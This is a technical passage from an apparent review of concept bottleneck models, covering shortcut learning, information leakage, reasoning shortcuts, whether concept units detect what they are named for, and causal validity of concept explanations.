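A model with hard concepts can also learn a shortcut without leakage if its training data is unbalanced. Suppose half of the training photographs show waterbirds, and the background matches the bird in 95% of them, with water behind waterbirds and land behind the rest. A head that uses only the hard concept "water background" is right 95% of the time. If the encoder always predicts this concept correctly, then $\hat{c} = c$ and the leakage $I(y;\hat{c} \mid c)$ is zero. But shuffling the backgrounds cuts accuracy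 to 50%, and concept interventions can't help because every concept value is already correct.

Enouen and Galhotra give two reasons why deleting the background concept may not be enough to fix the model. The remaining concepts may partly encode the background, which is a form of leakage, so the shortcut can remain after the deletion. The head may also have learned little about the relevant concepts because the background was so useful.

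They therefore also retrain the model on reweighted examples. A classifier learns to tell real pairs of background and label from pairs with shuffled labels. If it gives an example probability $\eta$ of being from the shuffled set, the example's weight is $\eta/(1-\eta)$. In the case above, waterbirds on land make up 2.5% of the real data and 25% of the shuffled data, so each gets a weight of 10. Waterbirds on water make up 47.5% and 25%, so each gets about 0.53. With these weights, the background no longer predicts the label. Together with altered training images, this raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of images by up to 26% over the original model.

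### Is leakage a kind of shortcut learning?

Makonnen and colleagues call leakage "an instance of shortcut learning" because the head uses information beyond the concepts themselves. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) likewise say that leakage can be seen as a form of shortcut learning, because the model uses a concept differently from how a human expert would.

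Espinosa Zarlenga, although a co-author of that paper, warns elsewhere against conflating leakage with shortcut learning. Shortcuts can make models unfair or unreliable on new data, but any neural network can learn them, with or without concepts. Treating them as a product of leakage could obscure their real origin and cut concept research off from existing work on robustness.

Much of this disagreement comes from defining a shortcut as a basis for the answer that the designer did not intend and that fails when conditions change. Any leak that the head uses meets the first criterion, because the designer intended the head to use only the named concepts, but only some leaks meet the second. A visible sign that cancer has spread is still relevant at another hospital, whereas a mark left by one hospital's scanner is not. Leakage and shortcuts also need separate tests, because a leakage score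 of zero does not rule out reliance on "beach", and a test with shuffled backgrounds would not reveal the leaked third property.

### How addition becomes subtraction

*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea of reasoning shortcuts to models that learn the label head as well as the concepts. In the paper's main example, a model receives images of two handwritten digits and must predict whether their sum is odd (label 1) or even (label 0). The intended concepts are the two digits. The training data contains every combination of odd and even digits except an even digit followed by an odd one.

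A model can fit this data perfectly by extracting only the parity of each digit (0 for even, 1 for odd) and subtracting the second parity from the first.

| Digits | In training? | True label | Extracted concepts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even, even | yes | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| odd, odd | yes | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| odd, even | yes | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| even, odd | no | 1 | 0, 1 | −1 |

The model labels every training pair correctly and every missing pair incorrectly. A digit determines its own parity, so the extracted concepts contain no information that the true digits lack, and the model does not leak. The concepts contain much less information than the digits, since they don't distinguish a 3 from a 7.

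To define what has gone wrong, let $g$ be the true concepts, $\alpha$ the map from true concepts to learned ones, $\beta$ the rule the head has learned and $\beta^*$ the true rule. The theory covers models trained without concept labels, whose units have no names at first. It therefore allows the model to reorder the concepts and rename their values. A model has the *intended semantics* if

$$\alpha(g) = \psi(P g) \quad \text{and} \quad \beta(c) = \beta^*(P^{-1}\psi^{-1}(c))$$

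Here $P$ reorders the concepts and $\psi$ renames each concept's values one to one. The head must undo both changes and then apply the true rule. A model that outputs "3" for every 7 and "7" for every 3 qualifies if its head treats "3" as 7 and "7" as 3. The parity model does not qualify, because it merges all the odd digits and no renaming can separate them again.

A *joint reasoning shortcut* is a solution that fits the training labels as well as possible but lacks the intended semantics. The concepts can be wrong, or the rule, or both, as in the subtraction example.

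### Counting the shortcuts

Bortolotti and colleagues count the deterministic shortcuts, in which the same true concepts always produce the same output. They take the number of pairs $(\alpha, \beta)$ that satisfy $\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta^*(g)$ for every combination $g$ of true concepts in the training data, then subtract the pairs with the intended semantics. If the rule $\beta$ is fixed in advance, only $\alpha$ can vary.

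For the parity task with every kind of pair in training, the reported counts are 64 shortcuts with a fixed rule and about 100,000 with a learned one. The stated range of digits is 0 to 4, but a direct count shows that these figures fit four digits, 0 to 3. With a fixed rule, the encoder must either preserve the parity of every digit or reverse all of them. Each of the four digits then has two possible values, so there are $2 \times 2^4 = 32$ encoders. Swapping the two digits leaves the sum unchanged, which doubles the count to 64 solutions. One of these is the intended solution, so 63 are shortcuts.

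If the encoder outputs only two of the four possible values, the learned rule's entries for the other two never affect a prediction, but the larger figure counts every way of filling them in as a separate shortcut. The last column does not count shortcuts separately when they differ only in these unused entries.

| Number of digits | Fixed rule | Learned rule | Learned rule, ignoring unused entries |
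|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 63 | 111,000 | 127 |
| 5 | 370 | 116 million | 1,400 |
| 8 | 262,000 | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 4.2 million |

Most of the gap at four digits therefore comes from parts of the rule that the model never uses. Learning the rule still adds many real shortcuts, and with eight digits there are about 16 times as many as with a fixed rule. The unused parts could also matter during an intervention, if a person enters a value that the encoder never produces.

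The count matters because of an identifiability theorem, which gives conditions under which the training data pins down the right solution. If a task has no deterministic joint reasoning shortcuts, every model that fits the labels as well as possible has the intended semantics, even if its concept predictions are probabilities. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The input determines the true concepts.
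- The true concepts determine the label.
- The head gains nothing by hedging. If two concept combinations lead to different labels, a mixture of them never gives any label a higher probability than the more confident of the two does alone.

The second assumption requires a complete concept set, so the theorem does not cover incomplete sets, where leakage is most useful. The third assumption does not hold for every model, but Bortolotti and colleagues show that it holds for most of the architectures they test. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) studies the related problem of deciding whether a set of rules allows shortcuts, including how much computation this requires.

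### What trained models learn

The task has no shortcuts if the model predicts the sum itself, instead of its parity, and processes each digit separately. In this setting, a concept bottleneck model trained without concept labels reached F1 scores of 0.98 for the labels and 0.99 for the digits, consistent with the theorem.

On the parity task, even when the training data included every kind of pair, the same design scored 0.90 for the labels and 0.09 for the digits. Several other models reached 0.99 for the labels, but none scored above 0.49 for the digits. A neuro-symbolic model with the correct rule built in scored only 0.43 for the digits. Most of the models merged digits, which Bortolotti and colleagues attribute to simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn the simplest solution that fits. On computer-generated scenes of coloured objects, with classes defined by a logical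 formula, label scores were again 0.99, but concept scores were between 0.19 and 0.25.

They then removed the (even, odd) pairs from training and added two kinds of supervision. Concept supervision gives the encoder the true digits. Rule supervision trains the head to give the right label from the true digits. The table shows label F1.

| Concept supervision | Rule supervision | Kinds of pair seen in training | Missing pairs |
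|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| none | full | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| full | none | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| full | full | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The third row is closest to a standard concept bottleneck model, which trains on concept labels. Recognising the digits is not enough in that row because the training data does not determine what the head should output for an even digit followed by an odd one.

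The second row is more surprising because a head that had fully learned the rule should get the missing pairs right even if the encoder extracted only parity. An even number plus an odd number is odd in either order. Rule supervision evidently did not determine how the head handles the encoder's outputs, perhaps because the head was trained on exact digits, while the encoder outputs probabilities.

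Several popular remedies failed to improve the concepts or the rule on the parity task, even in combination. These were a reconstruction penalty, which trains the model to redraw the image from its concepts; entropy maximisation, which spreads predictions evenly over the possible concept values; and contrastive learning, which trains the encoder to give altered copies of one image the same concepts and different images different ones. Rule supervision was similarly ineffective. Contrastive learning did largely stop the encoder from merging digits, but the encoder can still read some 3s as 5s without changing the parity of any sum.

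A few examples with concept labels may work better. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, tie each concept to prototypes, averages of a few labelled examples in the network's internal representation. Marconato and colleagues explain that if the concepts form separate clusters in that representation, one labelled example per concept leaves no more deterministic shortcuts than full concept labels would. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses a single labelled image per digit to identify each concept.

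The guarantee for prototypes applies to models with a fixed rule. When the head also had to learn the rule, the score on missing pairs was 0.40 even with full concept labels, so prototypes alone are unlikely to solve the problem. Marconato and colleagues consider it unknown whether stronger remedies for joint reasoning shortcuts exist.

### When leaked information becomes misleading

Previously useful leakage can also become harmful when conditions change. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when people correct concepts for inputs unlike the training data, such as a noisy but still readable x-ray. In a standard bottleneck, once an expert has corrected every finding, the head receives the same numbers as for a clean x-ray, so the noise no longer affects the predicted label.

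In concept embedding models and models with a side channel, by contrast, leaked information survives a correction, which makes these models accurate when concepts are missing. But with a noisy image, the surviving information may be unlike anything the head received in training. It can then make the head predict the wrong label even if every concept is correct, so interventions help less than they should. The researchers call this *leakage poisoning*. In one test with an incomplete concept set, a concept embedding model with every concept corrected was still significantly less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones.

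Their own model, MixCEM, tries to use leaked information only when the input looks familiar. Like a concept embedding model, it has a "present" and an "absent" vector for each concept, but it starts from fixed versions that are the same for every image. It then adds a residual vector computed from the image, which can carry leaked information. If $\bar{c}_i$ is the fixed vector for concept $i$ and $r_i(x)$ the residual, the combined vector is

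$$c_i = \bar{c}_i + (1 - H(\hat{p}_i))\, r_i(x)$$

where $H(\hat{p}_i)$ is the entropy, in bits, of the predicted probability that the concept is present. A confident prediction of 0.98 has an entropy of 0.14, so 86% of the residual gets through. A prediction of 0.6 has an entropy of 0.97, which leaves only 3%. This helps because concept predictions tend to be less certain on unusual inputs.

Training adds a loss for predicting the label from the fixed vectors and the true concepts alone, and drops residuals at random, so that the head has to work without leaked information.

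MixCEM kept the benefits of leakage on clean images. With a quarter of the CUB concepts, it identified 74.5% of the birds, about the same as a concept embedding model and far more than a standard jointly trained bottleneck (56.5%). On noisy images, corrections helped it much more than they helped other models that leak, with up to about a 48% improvement over the concept embedding model on the AwA2 animal photographs.

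Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also compared MixCEM with the best possible prediction from the corrected concepts alone, which a model should at least match. MixCEM usually did, but there were exceptions on two datasets with unreliable concept labels. It was still fragile without corrections. Noise in 5% of the pixels cut its accuracy on the reduced CUB task to 30%, compared with 24% for the concept embedding model.

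They also repeated Koh and colleagues' test in which the birds' backgrounds change after training. When the concept set was incomplete and every available concept was corrected, MixCEM was more than ten percentage points more accurate than a concept embedding model trained to respond well to interventions. They attribute this to the fixed vectors, which can't encode an individual image's background.

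The entropy gate is probably less useful against this kind of shortcut. If a bird is clearly visible but appears on another species' usual background, the concept predictions may stay confident, and the gate would then let the misleading background through. The method also depends on an expert who can still recognise the concepts. If noise hides a feature from the expert too, the expert can't correct the concept prediction, and some of the poisoning may remain.

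## Does a concept unit detect what its name says?

A concept unit has semantic validity if it responds to the property its name describes. High concept accuracy does not establish this. CUB's usual concept labels are class-level (the same for every photograph of a species), so an encoder that recognises the species can get all 112 concepts right without detecting any of them separately. For example, it can predict "black legs" by recognising the species from the bird's head and body. When a branch hides the legs, the label is still "black legs", so the encoder has to rely on such cues to predict it.

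Concepts that occur together cause the same problem even without class-level labels. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset whose only fruits are cherries. "Red fruit" and "circular fruit" are then true of the same images, so nothing in training determines which unit should respond to colour and which to shape.

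They also give a more general bound. Suppose an encoder predicts some concepts perfectly, and $s$ of their values are clues to another concept. Each clue appears in at least a share $\beta$ of images and is wrong at most a share $\alpha$ of the time. The encoder can then predict the other concept from the clues alone, with an error of at most

$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s$$

With ten clues, each present in 30% of images and wrong 5% of the time, the error is 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08. The 0.03 is the chance that no clue appears if the clues occur independently. But features of the same species tend to appear together, which leaves more images without a clue, so the real error could be higher.

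### What saliency maps show

A saliency map marks the pixels that most affect a network's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline image, such as random noise, to the input image. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

Margeloiu and colleagues applied all three methods to models trained on CUB, using training images whose concepts the models had predicted correctly. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird. For "leg colour", no method highlighted the leg. Jointly and independently trained models gave similar results, so the problem occurs even when the label loss does not reach the encoder.

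Models without human concept labels show similar faults. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) gives an example in which two such models highlight the area around a hamster's eye for the concept "pink mouth". That paper proposes a rival method, but Saralajew and colleagues measured the problem on CUB. They located the point where each unit responded most strongly and tested whether that point distinguished the right body part from its neighbours. A model trained on class-level labels scored 0.519, close to chance, even though they counted only concepts that were present and correctly predicted.

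Margeloiu and colleagues themselves suspect that existing saliency methods may be unsuited to concept bottlenecks, and Raman and colleagues cite earlier evidence that such methods are fragile. A gradient also measures the effect of tiny changes to pixels, which may differ from the effect of removing the leg.

### Changing the image outside the concept's region

Raman and colleagues instead changed the images and measured how the concept predictions responded. They define a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that determines its value. If a unit detects the concept itself, changes outside this region should not affect its output.

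Their strictest test searches for the most damaging change outside the region. For concept $j$ with encoder output $g_j$, it computes

$$\max_{x'} \; |g_j(x') - g_j(x)|$$

where $x'$ must match the original image $x$ inside the region. The score averages this over the concepts, and a value of 1 means that such changes can completely reverse the predictions. The test images had a triangle or a square at each of several positions, chosen independently, so no concept was a clue to another. All the encoders predicted every concept perfectly, yet all scored at least 0.4, and those with seven layers scored above 0.9. Deeper encoders did worse even when they had no more parameters than shallow ones.

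This is weak evidence about what the units normally detect, because an algorithm designed the changes to fool the network. In another test, closer to ordinary use, they covered a concept's own region, then the regions of unrelated concepts, and compared how much the prediction changed. The table includes COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with concepts such as "bowl".

| Images | Model | Own region covered | Unrelated region covered |
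|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Standard bottleneck | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Shapes | Concept embedding | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| CUB | Standard bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Label-free | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB | Concept embedding | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| COCO | Standard bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | Concept embedding | 0.024 | 0.020 |

On the shapes, the standard model behaved largely as intended, although it got the worst possible score on the strict test. On CUB, covering the relevant body part affected predictions hardly more than covering an unrelated one. In one example, the model still predicted a bird's tail colour with the tail covered. The CUB masks are rough because the dataset marks each part with a single point, so some of a part may stay visible. But larger masks around the tail also barely changed confident predictions.

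Raman and colleagues recommend concept embedding models, partly because they scored better on the strict test (0.72 against 1.00 for the standard model, where lower is better), but the masking results don't support this advice. A unit that detects a shape should respond strongly to masking that shape and much less to masking another. The embedding model responded almost equally to both.

A unit can fail these tests without leaking. If it infers leg colour from the rest of the bird and always outputs the correct 0 or 1, its output contains no information beyond the true concept. Raman and colleagues found that the oracle and niche impurity scores did not separate encoders that did well on the strict test from those that did badly. The explanation can still be circular, however, because "black legs" looks to the reader like evidence for the species, when the encoder may have recognised the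 species first and inferred the leg colour from it.

### Do better labels fix the problem?

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, attribute the mismatch between a concept unit's name and what it detects to the data rather than the architecture. They generated 10,000 images of three playing cards each, with one concept for each of the 52 cards, and trained models to name the poker hand. Each image was labelled only with the cards visible in it. They traced each concept prediction back to the pixels with layer-wise relevance propagation, another saliency method.

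For most concepts, 70–80% of the positive relevance fell on the correct card. For a network trained without concept labels, the share was 30–40%, about what an even spread over three cards would give.

In another version of the dataset, each type of hand always consisted of the same three cards. Most units then failed to pick out their own card. The two and four of hearts always appeared together, so nothing in the training data showed which card belonged to which concept. The four of clubs appeared in two types of hand, with different other cards in each, and its unit did respond to the right card. Class-level labels can therefore work if the combinations vary enough. Raman and colleagues also found that encoders trained on more combinations of concepts gave more consistent predictions for images with the same true concept value.

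The results on chest x-rays were mixed. For findings such as an enlarged heart, Furby and colleagues compared saliency maps with outlines drawn by radiologists. Even for the best concept, less than 40% of the positive relevance fell inside the outline. (This share is calculated over the whole image, so it is not comparable with the playing-card figures.) Labels for individual x-rays gave better results than class-level labels for some findings and worse for others.

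With class-level labels, the maps for different findings in the same x-ray looked much alike, which supports the argument about data. But those models had 636 to about 45,000 images, while the others had more than 220,000, so the amount of data may explain part of the difference.

On CUB, labeling individual photographs instead of whole classes raised Saralajew and colleagues' score only from 0.519 to 0.569. A network that computes features from small patches did not solve the problem either, because it limits how much of the image each feature can use but does not determine which part that should be.

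Models appear to locate concepts better when they are trained on images with each concept's region marked. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) reports that a model trained this way located 83.8% of concepts whose regions covered less than 1% of the image. Three models trained without marked regions located between 38.8% and 52.1%.

### When the concepts come from a language model

Many recent models take their concept names from a language model and have no human concept labels to check them against. Developers may therefore treat high label accuracy as a sign that the concepts are meaningful. Mahinpei and colleagues showed with random concepts that this inference is unsafe, and a theorem by Srivastava and colleagues explains why.

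A linear head on $k$ random concepts can approximate any linear classifier on a network's $d$ features, and the error bound given earlier falls linearly with $k$, reaching zero at $k = d$. The bound falls because the random directions span a $k$-dimensional subspace, which on average contains a share $k/d$ of the squared length of the classifier's weight vector. The head can reproduce that part of the weight vector exactly, so only the remaining share, $1 - k/d$, causes error. With 512 features, 256 random concepts halve the bound and 512 eliminate the error.

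Fewer concepts may be enough in practice. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* considers $d$-dimensional features that vary along only $m < d$ independent directions. In that case, $m$ random concepts almost surely preserve all the information in the features. For example, if 512 features vary along only 50 directions, 50 random concepts are enough. A head can then reconstruct the features from the concept scores and apply the original classifier, without using the meaning of any concept.

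### Limiting the number of concepts

Srivastava and colleagues propose comparing models at the same number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight for each class. For $C$ classes, $k$ concepts and head weights $W$, it is

$$\text{NEC} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\{W_{ij} \neq 0\}$$

A model may have thousands of concepts, but at an NEC of 5 each class can use only about five, so the head has less freedom to reconstruct the features from meaningless scores. The table shows label accuracy at this NEC. VLG-CBM is Srivastava and colleagues' own model, which uses a language model to list concepts and the object detector Grounding DINO to find them in the images.

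| Dataset and image network | Random directions | Label-free | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.5% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

With CLIP as the image network, the limit separates trained concepts from random ones. In the last row, which uses a ResNet-18, it largely fails to do so. Random directions beat the label-free model by 15 points, and averaged over NECs from 5 to 30, they reached 73.4%, compared with 75.8% for VLG-CBM. The likely reason is that this ResNet-18 had already learned to distinguish the bird species, so even a few random combinations of its features contain a lot of information about the species.

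Limiting the number of concepts also makes explanations more complete. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights per class, predictions on CUB changed for 49% of images with the label-free model and 81% with LaBo, another CLIP-based model. A list of the top five concepts would therefore have left out much of what determined these predictions. Only 0.12% of VLG-CBM's predictions changed, but its head had already been limited to an NEC of 5.

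NEC is less suitable for tasks with few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 limits the whole model to 15 concepts, even if images of the same class look very different. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, therefore count contributing concepts (NCC). A concept's contribution to a class is the size of its score times its weight. For each image and class, they find the smallest number of concepts that together make up 95% of the total contribution, then average these numbers. If five concepts contribute 4, 3, 2, 0.8 and 0.2, the largest three make up 90% and the largest four 98%, so the count is 4. The model can use different concepts for different images, so its vocabulary can stay large.

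### Birds identified by "bird pizza"

Limiting the number of concepts does little to prevent leakage if the concept labels themselves reveal the class. In VLG-CBM's original procedure, the language model lists features for each species, and the detector looks for them only in photographs of that species. A feature listed for only one species therefore counts as absent from every photograph of the others. Learning to predict that feature is nearly the same as learning to recognise the species, whatever the feature is called.

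De Santis and colleagues tested this by replacing every concept name with "bird" and a random dictionary word, such as "bird pizza", then repeating the annotation and training. They kept the word "bird" so that the detector would still mark some phrases as present. On CUB, the model's accuracy was close to the 76.7% of the network without a bottleneck. Each prediction needed only one or two concepts, so even a very strict limit on the number of concepts would not have exposed the problem.

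They then ran the detector for every concept on every photograph. Accuracy dropped substantially with both real and random names, but it was slightly higher with real names when few concepts contributed. At an NCC of 5, the model with real names was 69.1% accurate.

De Santis and colleagues' own model starts from features that a trained network already uses. A sparse autoencoder breaks these features into many rarely active units, which serve as candidate concepts, and GPT-4.1 names them from example images. The researchers treat each name as only a hypothesis about what the unit detects, so they train new units on GPT-4.1's labels for the named concepts. This model reached 73.7% on CUB at an NCC of 5, clearly better than the same procedure with random names. With ten or more contributing concepts, the random names did about as well.

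### Testing concepts against the true rule

Post-hoc models barely beat random directions on label accuracy, so *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* also examines the models' concepts directly, using computer-generated objects whose shape, colour and texture are known. It calls a set of concept directions faithful if they predict the true concepts as well as possible on the task's own images.

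The researchers fed each set of predicted concepts to two heads. One was trained on the predicted concepts as usual. The other applied the correct rule for deriving labels from true concepts, so it could succeed only if the predictions matched the concepts' names.

| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Labels, learned head | Labels, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, task images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
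| True labels, a quarter flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels, visually different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Accuracy with the learned head revealed none of the failures. With Grounding DINO's labels, the correct rule did little better than guessing among the 36 classes, even though concept accuracy was 85%. The detector often missed concepts that were present. Each object has only one shape, one colour and one texture, so most concepts are absent from any image, and a model can get most of them right by predicting "absent". The test with the correct rule is strict, because it could also fail if all the scores were slightly too low, but a person reading or correcting those concepts would still be misled.

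Random label flips did little damage because they were unrelated to the image, whereas the pretrained models' errors followed patterns in it. For example, a labeller that marks "boat" whenever it detects water teaches the unit to detect water. Learning a concept from a different kind of image causes another type of error, since stripes in an abstract pattern may not look like stripes on an object.

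Developers can estimate the second risk without concept labels for the task. They train a classifier to distinguish the images used to learn the concepts from the task images. If it misclassifies a share $\varepsilon$ of them, the estimated difference between the two sets is $2(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. Across pairs of datasets, the correlation between this estimate and the extra concept errors on the task images was above 0.9 on the generated objects and 0.85 in a test with CUB.

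### What label accuracy shows about meaning

High label accuracy shows that the concept scores together contain enough information to separate the classes, but not that the concepts are named correctly, because the model doesn't use the names to predict labels. If someone swapped the names "leg colour" and "wing colour" in a trained model, every label prediction would stay the same.

Beating random directions at the same NEC is better evidence, but the advantage may still come from class information in the labels. VLG-CBM's 35-point lead on CUB with CLIP came from the same annotation procedure that worked with "bird pizza". A fairer comparison needs concept labels assigned without reference to the class, but it would still evaluate the whole vocabulary rather than individual units. Testing whether the "leg colour" unit detects leg colour requires images that differ only in the bird's legs.

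## Does a concept that predicts the label also cause it?

A concept unit can detect exactly what its name describes and leak nothing, yet still mislead readers about what causes the label. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of a model that predicts lung cancer from the concepts "smoker" and "cough". Both help predict the disease, but smoking can cause it, while a cough is only a consequence. Someone who sees the two together might conclude that treating the cough lowers the risk of cancer.

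Suppose that 10% of a clinic's patients have lung cancer, and that 60% of those with cancer have a cough, compared with 20% of the others. The probability of cancer is then 0.06/(0.06 + 0.18) = 25% for a patient with a cough and 0.04/(0.04 + 0.72) ≈ 5% for one without. A model that detects every cough correctly and has learned these probabilities is as accurate as this concept allows.

The cough is causal in the sense that changing the concept changes the model's output, since switching it off lowers the prediction from 25% to 5%. But suppressing a patient's actual cough would not change whether they have cancer, because a cough suppressant does not remove a tumour. Researchers write $do(C=0)$ when someone sets $C$ to 0 instead of observing that it is 0. Here $P(\text{cancer} \mid \text{no cough})$ is 5%, but $P(\text{cancer} \mid do(\text{no cough}))$ is still 10%, the rate in the whole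 clinic.

A concept intervention shows only how the concept affects the model's output. If the model recorded a cough by mistake, switching the concept off gives the correct probability of cancer, 5%. If the patient has a cough and suppresses it, her probability of cancer stays at 25%, but the same edit still gives 5%. The model lacks causal validity for this concept because it assigns the cough an effect of 20 percentage points, when the true effect is zero.

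Concepts can also predict each other when neither causes the other. In *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024) note that patients with lung lesions tend to be on support devices, and they use such relationships to fill in uncertain concepts after an expert has supplied others. Removing the device would not cure the lesion, but the concepts only need to occur together for this to work.

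### Measuring a concept's effect on the output

An ordinary network has no concept value to overwrite, so testing a concept's effect means changing the image. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the causal concept effect as the average difference in the classifier's output $f(I)$ between images $I$ with and without the concept, when everything else stays the same:

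$$\text{CaCE}(C,f) = \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C=0)]$$

Without the *do*, the formula would compare images that contain the concept with images that don't, so the result would include the effect of anything correlated with the concept. Goyal and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that classified pictures of a single bar as horizontal or vertical. In one version, 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones were red, and the rest were green. A perfect classifier that ignores colour would answer "horizontal" for 60% of red bars and 40% of green ones, so the simple comparison gives an effect of 0.2. Repainting the bars would not change its answers, so the true effect is zero.

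| Red among horizontal / vertical bars | True effect | Two generated images | Real and generated image | Simple comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

TCAV, an older method that represents each concept as a direction inside the network, gave colour a score of 0.76 in the first case, although the network ignored colour.

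Exact repainting requires control over how the images are made. For other images, Goyal and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a code and redraws it, to generate images with or without the concept. Comparing two generated images gave an estimate close to the true effect. Comparing a real image with a redrawn version can explain individual predictions, but here it missed much of the effect. This second comparison was much more accurate on coloured digits, where it gave an estimate of 0.099 and the true effect was 0.094.

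The generator may also have learned the correlations it is supposed to remove, for example by drawing a car whenever it draws a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks. The label should have a large effect when treated as a concept, and a random dummy concept should have almost none. On the coloured digits, the label's effect was 0.152, out of a maximum of about 0.2, and the dummy concept's was 0.003. Failing either check suggests that the estimate is wrong, though a wrong estimate could still pass both. The definition also assumes that someone can change one concept alone, which is impossible when concepts exclude each other.

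*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) contrasts this approach with overwriting a bottleneck's concept scores. Overwriting assumes that the scores alone determine the output, and it may not work as intended if the concept set is incomplete. Neither method measures effects in the world. A CaCE of 0.58 for colour shows that the network relies on a shortcut, since changing a bar's colour doesn't change its orientation.

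### Directing the output through the concepts that are present

CaCE averages over all images, so it doesn't show whether a particular prediction depends on the concepts present in that image. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) measure this dependence and train a model for it. Their method comes from mediation analysis, which epidemiologists use to work out how much of a treatment's effect passes through each intermediate step. Here the intermediate steps are the concept representations.

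Each concept has a vector whose length indicates whether the concept is present, and a vector of length zero contributes nothing to the output. Three additional losses encourage the following behaviour:

- Switching on a concept that is absent from the image should not change the output.
- The separate contributions of the present concepts should add up to the correct output.
- The contributions of all concepts should add up to the total effect, without interactions.

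On the CUB bird photographs, the researchers set each concept to "absent" in turn and added up the changes in output. Concepts present in the photo accounted for 91.3% of the total change in their model and 41.6% in a standard bottleneck, although both models predicted the concepts accurately (99.6% and 97.7%). They did not use the new losses on CUB, so the difference comes from the architecture. In a simulated task where one aircraft follows another, the share was 94.5% with the losses, 88.1% without them and 50.0% for an earlier concept model. When 10% of the concept labels were wrong, the share in a related test fell from 97.3% to 71.6%, while concept accuracy barely changed.

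A high share is not always desirable, because the absence of stripes can be good evidence about a bird's species. Training a model to ignore concepts that someone switches on may also make it less responsive when an expert adds a finding it missed. The aircraft measure records how much a concept's vector changes the output while the concept's label stays the same. This effect comes from information beyond the label, so the design may redirect leakage through the present concepts instead of removing it.

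Rountree and colleagues limit their causal claims to the model's own output and leave effects in the world to future work.

### Using the label to clean the concepts

Whether a concept causes the label in the world depends on the process that produced the data. Researchers describe that process with a causal graph, in which an arrow from A to B means that changing A can change B. Bahadori and Heckerman (2020) drew such a graph for concept bottleneck models in *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis* to deal with hidden confounders, which are unrecorded factors that influence both the image and the concept labels.

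For example, the colours and reflections in one CUB photograph led an annotator to mark a pelagic cormorant's back as definitely green. The species' average score for a green back is 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. An encoder trained on such labels can learn to predict a green back from the lighting.

In their graph, the label $y$ determines the true concepts $d$. A confounder $u$, such as the light, affects both the recorded concepts $c$ and the image $x$:

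$$d = f_1(y) + \varepsilon_d, \qquad c = d + h(u), \qquad x = f_2(u,d) + f_3(y) + \varepsilon_x$$

The $\varepsilon$ terms are noise, and $f_3(y)$ allows for an incomplete concept set. To remove the confounder's influence, Bahadori and Heckerman borrow two-stage regression from economics. It relies on an instrument, a variable that is related to the quantity of interest but independent of the confounder. They use the label as the instrument:

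1. Estimate the average recorded concepts for each label, $\hat{d}(y) = \mathbb{E}[c \mid y]$.
2. Train the encoder to predict these averages from the image, in place of the recorded concepts.
3. Train the head to predict the label from the encoder's output, averaging over the encoder's uncertainty.
4. To explain a prediction, subtract each concept's average over the dataset and rank the concepts by what remains.

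The first step works because

$$\mathbb{E}[c \mid y] = f_1(y) + \mathbb{E}[h(u)] + \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_d]$$

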